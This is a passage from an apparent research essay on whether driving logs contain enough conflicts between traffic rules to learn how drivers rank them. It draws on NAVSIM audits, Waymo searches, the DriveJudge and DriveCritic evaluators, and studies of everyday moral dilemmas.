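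$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90.$$

With 100,000 clips, the probability of missing the conflict is still about 0.37. Reducing it to 0.05 would take roughly 300,000 clips.

One conflict is not enough to rank 14 rules in a strict order, which requires a comparison between each of the 13 pairs of neighboring rules. If each of these 13 conflicts arises independently, on average once per 100,000 clips, a set of 100,000 clips has only about a 0.3 percent chance of containing all of them. With a million clips, the chance is above 99.9 percent. A very large log could therefore settle the order if no conflict were much rarer than the rest. But some probably are, since a van in the lane is far more common than, for example, an ambulance behind a car at a red light.

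We also can't learn much about how rare a conflict is from a search that finds none. *Missing data as data* explains that if an event does not occur in *n* reports, a 95 percent confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3/*n* (the "rule of three"). Finding no example in 10,000 clips is therefore compatible with a rate as high as one in 3,333, 30 times the invented rate.

The observer in the van example loses nothing by ignoring routine clips, but those clips may seriously hinder a neural network that learns from the log. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, discuss this problem for crashes and near misses. A network learns through many small adjustments, each averaged over a batch of examples. Liu and Feng suppose that individual routine examples push the adjustment one way or the other but contribute nothing on average. Under a simplifying assumption,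 they prove that if one example in a million matters, averaging over everything makes the variance of the adjustment at least a million times larger than counting only the contributions that matter. The same should hold for conflicts between rules, if routine driving is as uninformative about priorities as the argument implies.

### Small trade-offs in ordinary driving

Recordings of ordinary driving contain plenty of evidence about how drivers trade speed against comfort and distance, because every trip takes some time at any speed, so there is always something to trade. The three rules in the van example can be satisfied completely, as when a driver keeps entirely to one side of a line, so ordinary driving that follows all three doesn't show which one the driver would put first.

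In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) use data from 15 minutes of traffic on a 640-meter stretch of US Highway 101. They cut a driver's trip into 50 five-second trajectories and used 35 of them to learn that driver's personal weights for speed, acceleration, jerk (sudden changes in acceleration), the time gaps to the vehicles ahead and behind, and the braking that the driver causes in others. On new scenes, models with personal weights matched the drivers better than a model with one set of weights for everybody. The claim that behavior without conflicts leaves priorities open therefore holds for rules that a driver can keep completely, but not for quantities that vary by degree.

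Huang, Wu and Lv fixed the weight on collisions at −10 instead of learning it from the data, because this made the model more accurate. The data were probably little help because of how such models learn. The method generates alternative trajectories for each scene and adjusts the weights until the model's average speed, comfort and so on match the driver's. If the driver never crashes but some of the alternatives do, the model always predicts more collisions than the data contain, and every adjustment makes the weight more negative. The weight stops falling only because the researchers also penalize large weights. We can infer from the recordings that drivers care a great deal about not crashing, but not how much, or what they would give up to avoid it.

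Mistakes on an empty street might also be evidence of drivers' priorities. In the calculation with the van, the driver's errors were equally likely to go either way. Huang, Wu and Lv assume instead that drivers choose better trajectories more often and that serious errors are rarer than minor ones. If that is right, and drivers with nothing in their way drift over the line far more often than they pass too close to parked cars, the line rule probably matters less to them than clearance. But they may also drift because a painted line is easy to miss. To infer priorities from mistakes, we would need to know how hard each rule is to keep, and we can't get that directly from the recordings.

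### Drivers who slow down early

We can learn about careful drivers' priorities from how they slow down before a blind bend, even if nothing is behind it. Suppose a driver gives up three seconds at every blind bend, and one bend in 500 hides something the driver would otherwise hit. The driver then gives up 1,500 seconds, or 25 minutes, for each collision avoided. If the driver has a realistic idea of the danger, avoiding a collision must be worth at least 25 minutes to them.

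The same habit removes evidence about the other priorities. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives an example, although its driver is a program. The program produces demonstrations in pairs of scenes where something blocks the view of the roadside, and a pedestrian steps out in only one scene of each pair. The program slows down before the obstruction in both. If the pedestrian appears, it brakes after a reaction delay, stops in time and drives on once the way is clear. We can learn from this that it gives up time to protect pedestrians, but not whether it would swerve over a solid line or brake hard with a vehicle close behind, because slowing down early prevents the situations that would force those choices.

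If careful drivers avoid most conflicts between clearance and the line rule, the recorded conflicts will come disproportionately from people who drove too fast around the bend. A learner would then take its priorities from the drivers whose judgment we have the least reason to copy.

### What law and experts can supply

A machine doesn't have to learn every priority from behavior. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022), which encodes parts of the UK Highway Code for a computer, ranks a police officer's directions above temporary signs, temporary signs above permanent signs, and permanent signs above everyday rules. Legal requirements, which the Code marks with "must", outrank advice, marked with "should". If two "should" rules conflict, the car can follow either. Much of the van problem may be a conflict of this last kind.

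*DriveCombo* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about combinations of traffic rules, has a fuller, nine-level hierarchy. Pedestrians' lives come first, followed by emergency vehicles, officers on the scene, traffic lights, signs and road markings, with defensive driving near the bottom. If keeping a meter from the van counts as defensive driving, the line rule outranks clearance. The hierarchy does not include progress, so three of the six orders remain: L, C, P; L, P, C; and P, L, C. A driver following any of them would either wait or squeeze past. If most people cross the line instead, somebody has to decide whether the machine should follow the hierarchy or do what most people do.

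Experts can specify more priorities than the law does. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a base order for rules whose priorities tend to be similar across states and countries. Engineers then refine that order for each place. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) tested an expert-written rulebook of 14 rules. It leaves only four pairs unranked, such as clearance on the left and clearance on the right. If every other pair has a strict ranking, only 12 of the 87 billion possible orders fit the rulebook. For most priorities, then, asking a few experts may be far more efficient than searching through recordings.

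But the experts may be wrong. Helou and colleagues showed 65 people pairs of simulated drives and asked them to pick the more reasonable drive in each. The rulebook could not rank 118 of the 1,682 pairs, and on the rest it matched the crowd's overall verdict 78.9 percent of the time, compared with 84.1 percent for the median annotator. The experts did fairly well by this standard, and some of the gap may come from how the rules measure violations rather than how they are ranked. Still, recordings without conflicts could not have revealed the disagreement, because they fit every possible ranking of the rules equally well.

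### Whether rare conflicts matter

A conflict that almost never arises might not be worth learning how to resolve. That depends on how often it arises across everyone who uses the same priority order, and on how much harm the wrong choice does.

If each clip lasts 20 seconds, the invented rate of one conflict in 100,000 clips amounts to one conflict in about 556 hours of driving. A person who drives for an hour a day would encounter it about once every year and a half. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each driving 12 hours a day, would encounter it about 65 times a day, or nearly 24,000 times a year. If the cars share the same software, they probably share the same wrong priority.

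Suppose first that the mistake is waiting a minute behind a van when crossing the line would have been fine. Over a year, the fleet loses about 400 of its 13 million hours. Passengers would be annoyed, but it would be hard to justify a research project to fix this.

Now suppose the mistake kills someone in one conflict out of 10,000, which would cause about 2.4 deaths a year. At an average of 20 miles per hour, the fleet covers roughly 260 million miles a year. Liu and Feng give a figure of about 100 million miles per fatality for human-level driving, so a fleet as safe as human drivers would have about 2.6 deaths a year from all causes. One wrong priority would nearly double the fleet's deaths, even though most drivers would go more than a year without meeting the conflict. Liu and Feng also mention demands that automated cars be between 2 and 100 times safer than people. If the fleet had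 to be ten times safer, this one conflict would cause about nine times as many deaths as the target allows.

The objection is therefore right about many conflicts. Nobody needs to know the exact priority of every minor rule, and it makes sense to focus on the pairs of rules for which the frequency of conflict multiplied by the harm from a wrong choice is largest. But that harm can vary by many orders of magnitude, so a conflict that never appears in 10,000 clips may still be among the most important to get right.

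## How often rules conflict in recorded behavior

Nobody seems to have counted genuine conflicts in a driving log, so there is no measured figure to replace the invented rate of one in 100,000 clips. Researchers have instead counted unusual scenes and broken rules. The counts of broken rules are more useful, because a driver in a genuine conflict has to break at least one of the rules involved. The number of scenes with a broken rule is thus an upper limit on the number of genuine conflicts among those rules. The true number may be much lower, since drivers also break rules they could easily have kept.

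### A search for unusual driving

The largest count of unusual scenes comes from Waymo's logs. Xu and colleagues searched 6,391,012 miles of recent driving, using hand-written criteria and a language model that can interpret images. About 0.1 percent of the driving, or 6,888 miles, met the criteria. Human reviewers then kept about 30 percent of those miles, or roughly 0.03 percent of the total.

Xu and colleagues call these scenes "long-tail" driving. Liu and Feng note that the term has no clear definition, but it usually refers to a seemingly endless variety of dangerous situations, each of them very rare. A long-tail scene need not involve a conflict between rules. Xu and colleagues' 11 categories include construction zones, cyclists, vehicles cutting in, and objects such as furniture or animals in the road, but none of them refers to rules that a driver can't follow at the same time. A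 sofa in the road is rare, but a driver can go around it without breaking any rule if the next lane is empty.

Conversely, rules can conflict in common scenes. Delivery vans block lanes every day in most cities, and the reviewers removed scenes that weren't unusual enough. They could easily have discarded the van scene, even though it puts three rules in conflict. The rate of genuine conflicts could therefore be higher or lower than one mile in 3,100.

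Some of the scenes probably contain a conflict between rules. Xu and colleagues mention a car that has to avoid a falling scooter, where safety should matter more than a comfortable ride, and they think driving partly off the road can be reasonable in an emergency. They don't report how many scenes are like this.

Liu and Feng use "curse of rarity" for the problem that most data contain little information about very rare events. They point out that collecting only crashes would not solve it, because a learner also needs the near misses in which the driver avoided a crash. Similarly, to learn how drivers rank the line rule and clearance when the two conflict, we need data on drivers who stayed behind the line as well as those who crossed it.

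The events that concern Liu and Feng are far rarer than Waymo's unusual scenes. Besides the figure of one death per 100 million miles, they report about one disengagement, in which a human takes over from the automated system, per 50,000 miles in California in 2021. But the frequency of dangerous events depends heavily on how researchers define them. *SinD 2.0* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) counts a safety-critical event whenever two road users are within three seconds of colliding, or pass through the same spot within three seconds of each other. By that definition, the six Chinese intersections in its dataset produced more than 1,400 events an hour.

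### Rules that drivers broke

*When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to counting conflicts. It audits NAVSIM, a benchmark for driving software built from scenes in the nuPlan logs. For each of 103,288 training scenes, Guo and colleagues scored about four seconds of the human driver's path against the benchmark's rules. The driver scored zero on at least one rule in 12,576 scenes, or 12.2 percent. The audit also covers 16,384 alternative trajectories for each scene, so we can check whether any of them kept the rule that the driver broke.

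| Rule | Scenes where the driver scored zero | Share of all scenes | Of these, scenes where no alternative passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 9,982 | 9.7% | 151 |
| Traffic lights | 2,156 | 2.1% | 1,057 |
| Driving direction | 876 | 0.85% | 386 |
| Time to collision | 18 | 0.02% | 9 |
| At-fault collision | 10 | 0.01% | 5 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0 | 0 | – |

Drivers often broke the less serious rules but almost never the most serious ones. Lane-keeping failures were about a thousand times as common as at-fault collisions, partly because the lane rule is strict. A car fails if it spends two seconds in a row more than half a meter from the center of its lane, except at intersections. In nearly a third of the failures, the driver stayed within a meter of the center. In about 9 percent, the driver went more than 3.5 meters from it, roughly the width of a lane. The count therefore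 probably includes lane changes and detours around stopped vehicles as well as careless steering.

At most about 12 percent of these scenes can contain a genuine conflict among the six rules, or slightly more if half marks for driving direction count as failures. This limit does not cover progress, because the audit compares the driver's progress only with itself and so gives every driver full marks for it. A driver who waited two minutes behind the van would appear to have kept every rule.

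In all but 151 of the lane-keeping failures, at least one alternative stayed in lane. Those drivers could probably have stayed in lane too, but the published counts don't show whether doing so would have broken another rule. In about half of the traffic-light failures, no alternative passed. The car may already have been too close to the light to stop, for example. If no available trajectory keeps a rule, that rule is not part of a genuine conflict as defined earlier.

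Another of Guo and colleagues' calculations gives a rough number for conflicts among the more serious rules. They ranked the alternatives with a formula that rules out any trajectory that fails on collisions, drivable area, driving direction or traffic lights, or that scores zero on all the remaining measures. In 1,589 scenes, the formula ruled out every alternative. In at most 1,448 of these (the sum of 1,057, 386 and 5 in the table), every alternative broke the same rule. In the remaining 141 or more, each of the four rules was kept by at least one alternative, but the formula still ruled out all of them.

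Those 141 scenes, about one in 730, look like genuine conflicts. However, a real driver has far more than 16,384 options, and one not on the list might have kept every rule. The count also excludes most conflicts that involve lane keeping or progress, such as the one behind the van.

### How the designers chose the scenes

The steep drop from lane keeping to collisions may have a lot to do with how NAVSIM's designers selected scenes. According to Guo and colleagues, the designers' documentation describes removing every scene in which the human driver scored below 0.8 on an earlier version of the benchmark's score. That version covered collisions, time to collision and the drivable area. It did not cover lane keeping or traffic lights, and every human driver in the remaining scenes passed its check on driving direction. The three rules that drivers hardly ever broke are therefore the three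 that the screening could detect.

Guo and colleagues reconstructed the earlier score and found that the screening had wrongly kept at least 34 scenes scoring below 0.8, including 20 with an at-fault collision under the older scoring. None of these scenes had a driver who left the drivable area.

Suppose a driver swerves onto the sidewalk to avoid hitting a child. The driver scores zero for leaving the drivable area, so the screening should remove the scene, along with its evidence that avoiding a collision outranks staying on the road. Because of this screening, we can't use the rule of three to conclude that real drivers leave the road in fewer than one scene in 34,000, as we could with unscreened data.

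The designers also removed easy scenes, in which a car that kept a constant speed would have scored above 0.8. That probably made conflicts more common than in the raw logs, while removing the low-scoring human drivers made conflicts less common. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

### Compliance in other recordings

Other studies of how well people follow traffic rules suggest that the pattern is real, but less steep than in NAVSIM. Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues checked four datasets in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (2024). Depending on the dataset, between 0.04 and 1.76 percent of road users crossed a solid line, and at most 0.42 percent came within two seconds of a collision. In the nuPlan logs, which NAVSIM draws on, the near-collision rate rounds to zero. But in Argoverse 2, another large collection of city driving, crossing a solid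 line was only about twice as common as a near collision. Some of these breaches are errors in the data. One dataset contains cars traveling at almost 100 meters per second, and others that appear more than three meters over a solid line, probably because the software got their size or orientation wrong.

Drivers also commit small breaches of a rule more often than large ones. In *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022) measured how closely drivers in a Waymo dataset followed two rules. The first was to stay three seconds behind the vehicle in front. Over half of the drivers kept the full distance, and nearly 80 percent kept at least three-quarters of it on average. The second was the speed limit, which drivers kept more than 60 percent of the time and rarely exceeded by more than a third. Many real breaches may therefore be like passing the van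 with 98 centimeters to spare, which a strict ranking handles badly.

Esterle and colleagues tested their formalized rules on recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China. About one lane change in four left an unsafe gap to the vehicle behind. Only about 1 percent of the German drivers and just over 2 percent of the Chinese drivers broke the "zipper merge" rule, which requires drivers to take turns where a lane ends. Drivers therefore broke what is probably the more serious rule more often. But in dense traffic, a driver who waits for a safe gap may not get to merge, so some of the unsafe lane changes may involve genuine conflicts between safety and progress.

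Esterle and colleagues also point out a contradiction in German law that could in principle cause a conflict every time a lane ends. Merging drivers must give way to traffic on the main carriageway, but under the zipper rule that traffic must let them in, and the law does not make either rule an exception to the other. Each rule applies to a different driver, however, and either driver can comply by waiting, so this looks more like a disagreement about who should go first than a genuine conflict for one driver.

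The highest rates of rule-breaking come from Li and colleagues, who filmed intersections in four Chinese cities from drones. At one intersection in Chongqing, 53 percent of vehicles crossed a solid line shortly before the stop line. The rates were 26 percent in Xi'an, 24 percent at a second intersection in Chongqing and 21 percent in Tianjin. At the second Chongqing intersection, 18 percent of motor vehicles ran a red light. A program labeled the violations, and nobody has checked all the labels, so errors in the map or the signal timing could affect the rates.

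These numbers are far higher than Kurenkov and colleagues' figures for solid lines, perhaps partly because Li and colleagues studied vehicles approaching a stop line, where drivers have a reason to change lanes at the last moment. It seems very unlikely that half of the drivers in Chongqing had to cross the line to keep some other rule. Many of them probably noticed late that they were in the wrong lane. The upper limit on conflicts is therefore too high here to be very informative.

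### Forgiving what the human did

NAVSIM's designers added a human-reference filter because a good driver sometimes has a reason to break a rule. If the human driver broke a rule in a scene, the benchmark does not penalize software for breaking the same rule there. A car that crosses the line to pass the van would lose no points if the human had crossed it too. The designers warned that the filter could hide important failures.

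The filter has a much larger effect when developers use it to produce training labels. Guo and colleagues studied the labels for GTRS, a planner that learns to score 16,384 candidate trajectories in each scene. Each candidate gets a separate label for each rule. If the human driver scored zero on a rule, the filter marks every candidate as passing it. In 11,237 scenes, or 10.9 percent, this erased a difference between candidates that passed a rule and those that failed it.

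When the human driver moves away from the center of the lane to pass an obstacle, the filter can give full marks for lane keeping to a candidate that moves much farther away. Across the scenes where the filter erased a lane-keeping distinction, the driver's greatest distance from the center had a median of 1.43 meters, compared with 6.09 meters for the candidates whose labels changed from fail to pass. About two-thirds of those candidates also left the drivable area, though they still lost marks for that under a separate rule.

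In effect, the filter turns an outranked rule into an exception, so the lane rule no longer gives the planner any reason to stay close to its lane. The filter also acts on the scenes most needed for learning priorities, because in every genuine conflict among these rules, the driver must break one of them.

GTRS seems to have learned less about lane keeping from these scenes. Guo and colleagues tested how well it could separate candidates that stayed in lane from those that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On new scenes, its median score was 0.71 where the human had broken the lane rule and 0.98 in comparable scenes where the human had kept it.

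They then trained the planner a little further, with either the original labels or the filtered ones. With the original labels, its lane-keeping score was 2.5 to 3.5 points higher in scenes where the human had broken a rule. But its plans became less consistent from one moment to the next, and its overall benchmark score did not clearly change, so it is hard to say that its driving improved. Removing the filter also causes problems because the unfiltered labels provide no ranking in the 1,589 scenes where Guo and colleagues' formula rules out every candidate.

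### Why conflicts are missing

A conflict may be missing from a dataset because it rarely happens, because drivers avoid it, or because someone removed it. The Waymo search by Xu and colleagues is the best evidence that unusual scenes rarely happen, because it started from a very large set of logs. Even in those logs, careful driving probably accounts for some of the scarcity.

The people who drive the recording cars may be unusually careful. NuPlan's operators had instructions to drive safely and knew the car was recording them. *Pragmatic Neuroethics* mentions laboratory experiments in which people cheated more when they thought nobody would find out. Drivers probably also behave better when they know they are being recorded. Drivers filmed by a drone are less likely to know it, which may be one reason rule-breaking was so common in the Chinese recordings, although the roads and traffic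 were also different.

Researchers remove conflicts in several ways, often for good reasons. Kurenkov and colleagues recommend filtering noise and undesirable driving out of some datasets before training, which makes sense for imitating good drivers. Bogdoll and colleagues excluded vehicles moving slower than 5 kilometers per hour from their analysis of following distance, because most were parked, in a traffic jam or at a red light. From their analysis of speed limits, they excluded anyone driving below 80 percent of the limit. Both exclusions would remove a driver who waits behind the van but could keep one who crosses the line. Anyone who used the remaining data to learn priorities would see drivers almost never giving up progress.

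Removed scenes are probably the easiest to recover, if someone has kept the raw logs. If the conflict is just rare, recording more miles of driving will eventually capture it, but if careful drivers avoid it, recording the same drivers for longer may not help much.

### Conflicts in everyday life

Kasenberg and Scheutz may still be right that norm conflicts are common in everyday life, even if each particular conflict is rare. If any two norms conflict in one situation out of 100,000, a list of 14 rules, which contains 91 pairs, would produce a conflict in about one situation out of 1,100. A list of 1,000 norms contains 499,500 pairs and would produce an average of five conflicts in every situation. That average is unrealistic because most norms don't apply at the same time. Still, someone with enough norms could face conflicts all the time but hardly ever the same one twice. A machine that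 has to learn how two specific norms rank would still find few examples.

There is little direct evidence on how often everyday norms conflict. *Pragmatic Neuroethics* mentions only a handful of studies that measured morally relevant behavior with diaries or experience sampling, which usually involves prompting people at various times during the day to report what is happening to them. In one experience-sampling study, published by Hofmann and colleagues in 2014, people reported a moral or immoral event in 28.9 percent of episodes. Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023), who describe this study in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, caution that repeated questions about morality may make people notice or report more of it.

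In a survey by Atari and colleagues, participants estimated that about 21.5 percent of their conversations touched on morality. The researchers also analyzed 50,961 snippets of speech from a separate group of 542 people, who carried a recorder that switched on at intervals. Only 4.7 percent of the snippets had moral content. The figure for Facebook posts was 2.2 percent.

Even the 4.7 percent figure doesn't measure how often norms conflict. One of the snippets counted as moral, under the heading of care, begins "I love you too sweet pea", which doesn't seem to involve a dilemma. On the other hand, people can face a conflict without talking about it. Someone who stays late to help a colleague and misses dinner with their family may never mention the choice. The recordings therefore can't show whether Kasenberg and Scheutz are right.

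*Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts* directly counts self-control conflicts. Of its 41,461 experience-sampling reports, 33.9 percent mentioned one, typically trouble starting to study or resisting food. Most of these conflicts were between a goal and a temptation, so they would count as norm conflicts only if giving in to the temptation also satisfied some norm. The same method could presumably be used to ask people about norms.

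The largest collection of everyday dilemmas comes from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) sorted 369,161 posts into 29 types of dilemma, with some posts fitting several types. In 44.2 percent of posts, one person in a relationship may have done something the other disapproved of. Failing to do what the other person expected came up in 24 percent, and a broken promise in 9 percent.

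Yudkin and colleagues use "dilemma" for any difficult everyday situation in which the right action is uncertain, so many posts may not contain a conflict between norms. For example, someone who was rude for no reason and feels bad about it broke only one norm. But one type, "revelation", looks like a conflict between honesty and kindness, because it covers people who may have caused harm or hurt feelings by telling the truth. It appears in 14.3 percent of the posts, or about 53,000.

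We can't tell from the forum how often people face such conflicts, because they post only when they are in doubt. Yudkin and colleagues also asked a representative sample of 510 Americans to describe a time when they worried that they were in the wrong. The common types of dilemma were broadly similar to those on the forum, with a correlation of 0.73, but this question also selects for doubt. The forum is still a large record of conflicts that, according to the people who posted them, actually happened. It contains so many because users select their difficult moments, whereas a driving log records everything.

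### Which conflicts are scarce

A driver facing a conflict between two rules must break one of them, so the number of conflicts can't exceed the total breaches of both rules. NAVSIM's 103,288 scenes include 10 at-fault collisions and no cases of leaving the drivable area, so at most 10 scenes can contain a conflict between those two rules. Such conflicts would probably be very rare even without the screening. Recorded conflicts between serious rules like these do seem to be scarce.

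The ceiling for collisions and lane keeping is much higher, at 9,992, and nearly all of those breaches are of the lane rule. Some of these drivers may have left their lane to avoid hitting something. That would be evidence that avoiding a collision outranks staying in lane, which most people already know.

The premise that dilemmas are scarce is much weaker for everyday rules such as keeping to one side of a line, leaving enough clearance and making progress. Drivers often break these rules, and they regularly meet stopped vehicles that could force them to choose which rule to break. A large log of city driving probably contains many such conflicts, among far more careless breaches. The same log could still have no case of a driver who had to choose between leaving the road and hitting the car in front.

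## Finding conflicts in driving logs

Mining means searching a log of ordinary driving for conflicts between rules. Its advantage is that the choices are real, made by people who were trying to get somewhere and could have crashed. But a log records only what the car did, so researchers have to establish that the driver broke a rule, that the rule applied, and that the driver could not have followed it without breaking another.

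### From broken rules to conflicts

No single project seems to do all of this, but the parts exist, and they fit together in a natural order:

1. Write the rules as formulas, with their thresholds.
2. Score every recorded trajectory, and keep the ones that break a rule.
3. Discard breaches that come from errors in the recording.
4. Discard breaches that fall under an exception.
5. Look for a trajectory that would have kept every rule, and discard the breach if there is one.
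6. Ask people to judge what is left.

The second step removes most of the log. In Guo and colleagues' audit of NAVSIM, for example, the driver did not score zero on any rule in nearly 88 percent of scenes.

The third step matters because small errors can look like breaches. If the software draws the van half a meter too wide on the passing side, a driver who left a meter of space appears to have left only half a meter. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, describe tracking software that swaps the identities of two vehicles, loses a vehicle for a while or reports the same one twice. They reconnect the broken tracks, run the tracker backward from later frames, and use a vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, to remove boxes that contain no real object.

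For the fourth step, Manas and colleagues describe monitors that store each rule with layers of exceptions, so that a normally illegal maneuver can be logged as permissible in an emergency. Under the British exception for stationary vehicles, this step would discard most drivers who crossed a solid line to pass the van on a clear road, but keep any who did so with traffic coming.

The fifth step is the hardest. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for determining whether and how a planned trajectory that breaks traffic rules can be repaired. The method combines a solver for logical formulas with a calculation of where the car could go. It was built for automated cars on the road, but the same check on a recorded trajectory could show whether the driver could have avoided breaking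 a rule. The answer would depend on the moment from which the check starts. A driver who came around the bend too fast might still have been able to avoid a violation five seconds before reaching the van, but not one second before.

If no trajectory keeps every rule, one way to find which rules conflict is to drop them one at a time. Suppose the rules are to keep clearance, stay within the line, make progress and wear a seat belt. Without the seat-belt rule, the driver still can't keep the rest, so we leave it out. Without the clearance rule, the driver can keep the rest by squeezing past, so we put it back. The same happens with the other two, so these three rules conflict. For a list of 14 rules, this takes 14 checks, compared with 16,383 for testing every combination. If only one rule remains, nobody could have kept it even on its own, so there is no conflict between rules.

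This procedure also shows which rules won, because the driver could have broken any one of the remaining rules and kept the others.

Some of the remaining drivers will have been careless. They may have missed the line or been looking at a phone, which is one reason to have human judges review the remaining cases. In practice, researchers tend to skip the fourth and fifth steps and leave those questions to the judges as well.

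### Driving that scores badly but looks reasonable

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of this kind at the chip company NVIDIA. The researchers started with a public collection of more than 300,000 20-second clips, or about 1,700 hours. They scored the human driving with the rules of NAVSIM's standard metric and selected low-scoring segments. Annotators then looked at 10,732 segments, judged whether the driving was reasonable in the circumstances, and gave a short reason. The researchers cut these segments into 33,577 two-second windows, and the annotators had judged 15.3 percent of the windows to be driving failures.

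That leaves about 28,400 windows from low-scoring segments in which the annotators accepted the driving. In one, a driver crosses a double yellow line because a truck has stopped in front, which is almost exactly the van example. The annotators rejected a driver who stayed in the oncoming lane too long and another who cut across it while turning left.

Sun and colleagues used these judgments to train DriveJudge, a vision-language model that determines which of seven rules are relevant in a scene. The rules cover collisions, time to collision, lane keeping, driving direction, the drivable area, progress and comfort. Ordinary code then calculates and combines the scores for the relevant rules.

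The annotators said only whether the driving was reasonable, so Sun and colleagues had to work out which rules were relevant. Let $y$ be 1 if the annotators accepted the driving and 0 if they rejected it. Let $s_m$ be the driver's score on rule $m$, where 1 means full compliance, and let $\tau_m$ be a threshold for that rule. The label $g_m$ is then

$$g_m = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } y = 1 \text{ and } s_m < \tau_m \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

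A rule is labeled 0, meaning "irrelevant", in a scene if the driver broke it and people still found the driving reasonable. Every other rule is relevant. The thresholds range from 0.4 for the drivable area to 0.9 for collisions. Sun and colleagues chose them so that scores based on the labels would agree with the annotators as often as possible, and the scores agreed 93.8 percent of the time.

Most of the remaining disagreement is probably about driving that people rejected even though it did well on all seven rules, because the labels can be used to excuse a breach but not to add a missing rule. For example, the annotators rejected one driver for running a red light, and none of the seven rules covers traffic lights.

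Sun and colleagues tested DriveJudge on 1,083 samples, of which 23.3 percent were failures. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a metric scores a randomly chosen reasonable sample higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 50 percent. The standard metric reached 57.7 percent and DriveJudge 78.9 percent. A vision-language model trained to give a score directly, without calculating any rules, reached 68.7 percent, so the rules seem to add a good deal to what the model can do alone.

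The comparison puts the standard metric at a disadvantage. Sun and colleagues picked the segments because that metric gave the human drivers low scores, which left little room for it to separate good driving from bad. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary driving.

### What "irrelevant" leaves open

Suppose a driver crosses the line to pass the van, and the annotators accept it. The driver has broken the rules on lane keeping and driving direction, so both get the label "irrelevant". There are several possible reasons:

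- The law makes an exception for stopped vehicles.
- The rules applied, but something more important outranked them.
- The threshold was too strict, and the driver barely left the center of the lane.
- The map was wrong.

Only the second is evidence about priorities, but the label is the same in all four cases.

The annotators' verdicts contain more information than the label. They accepted a driver who crossed into the oncoming lane to pass a truck and rejected one who stayed there too long. This suggests that the rule still counted and the size of the breach mattered, as it would if something had outranked the rule. But once DriveJudge treats a rule as irrelevant, it ignores the rule's score, so the size of the breach no longer matters. The same is true of NAVSIM's human-reference filter.

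The label doesn't show which rule took priority, either. In the van example, the other five rules all count as "relevant" simply because the driver didn't break them. The driver may have crossed the line for clearance, progress or both. Comfort is also on the list, though the van didn't threaten it.

The annotators' short reasons may be more useful here than the labels. If an annotator gives a stopped truck as the reason, we at least know what the driver was avoiding. Researchers could sort these reasons by the rule each one relies on, which would be much less work than collecting new judgments.

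### Comparing the driver with an alternative

To tell which rule a driver put first, we need to know what else the driver could have done. Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, searched NAVSIM for scenes in which the human driver failed on lane keeping but made good progress. They paired each driver's path with an alternative that stayed in the lane, scored at least 0.2 lower on progress (on a scale from 0 to 1), and had perfect scores on the other rules. Judged by the metric, such a pair is a choice between lane keeping and progress.

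Song and colleagues also built "mirror" pairs, in which the driver stayed in the lane and made little progress while the alternative path left the lane and got further. Without these pairs, a model could have learned to always choose the path that leaves the lane.

One of the researchers judged 663 test pairs of these two kinds and preferred the human's path in 608 of them, or 91.7 percent. Song and colleagues report that the researcher nearly always preferred it in both kinds. A fixed ranking of lane keeping and progress can't explain that, because it would favor the human's path in one kind of pair and the alternative in the other. Something else in the scenes, such as a pedestrian about to cross, probably decided many of the cases. The recorded paths may also have just looked more natural than the alternatives.

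Another 503 test pairs differed only in progress, and the researcher preferred the human's path in 304 of them. Always choosing the human's path would therefore have matched 912 of the 1,166 verdicts, or 78 percent. The model that Song and colleagues trained matched 76 percent, without any label identifying the human's path. An evaluator can do well on this test by recognizing human driving, even if it has learned nothing about priorities.

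A pair also doesn't prove that there was a conflict. One of its paths kept the lane but made less progress, and a third path might have kept the lane without losing progress. In many cases, it should be possible to check for such a path among the alternatives that Guo and colleagues scored.

Both projects also removed pairs that were hard to judge. Song and colleagues discarded some before counting. Sun and colleagues reused the test pairs and removed another 304 of the 1,166. In many of these, the two paths differed only in whether the car crept forward or stood still, so removing them did little harm. But a pair can also be hard to judge because two rules matter about equally, and dropping those pairs makes people's priorities look clearer than they are.

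### Drivers who waited behind the van

A search for broken rules can miss drivers who gave something up to keep a rule. Suppose 100 drivers come up behind the van on a clear road. Sixty wait, 30 cross the line and 10 squeeze past. The table shows how many of these drivers a search would find, depending on its rules.

| Rules in the search | Waited | Crossed the line | Squeezed past |
|---|---|---|---|
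| Line | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Line and clearance | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Line, clearance and progress | 60 | 30 | 10 |

Most of the drivers rank progress last, but a researcher using the second search would see 40 drivers, none of whom gave up progress, and would conclude that three-quarters of drivers rank the line rule last. Searching more logs wouldn't help, because the search would leave out the drivers who waited every time.

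The obvious solution is to add a progress rule, but progress is hard to score. A 20-second clip can't show whether a driver reached the end of the block within a minute. NAVSIM compares the distance a driver covers in about four seconds with the distance covered by a reference planner. By that measure, the human drivers in its training scenes averaged 0.88, so falling short is common. But NAVSIM drops the comparison if the planner covers less than 5 meters, so a driver who waits behind the van loses no points if the planner also stops there.

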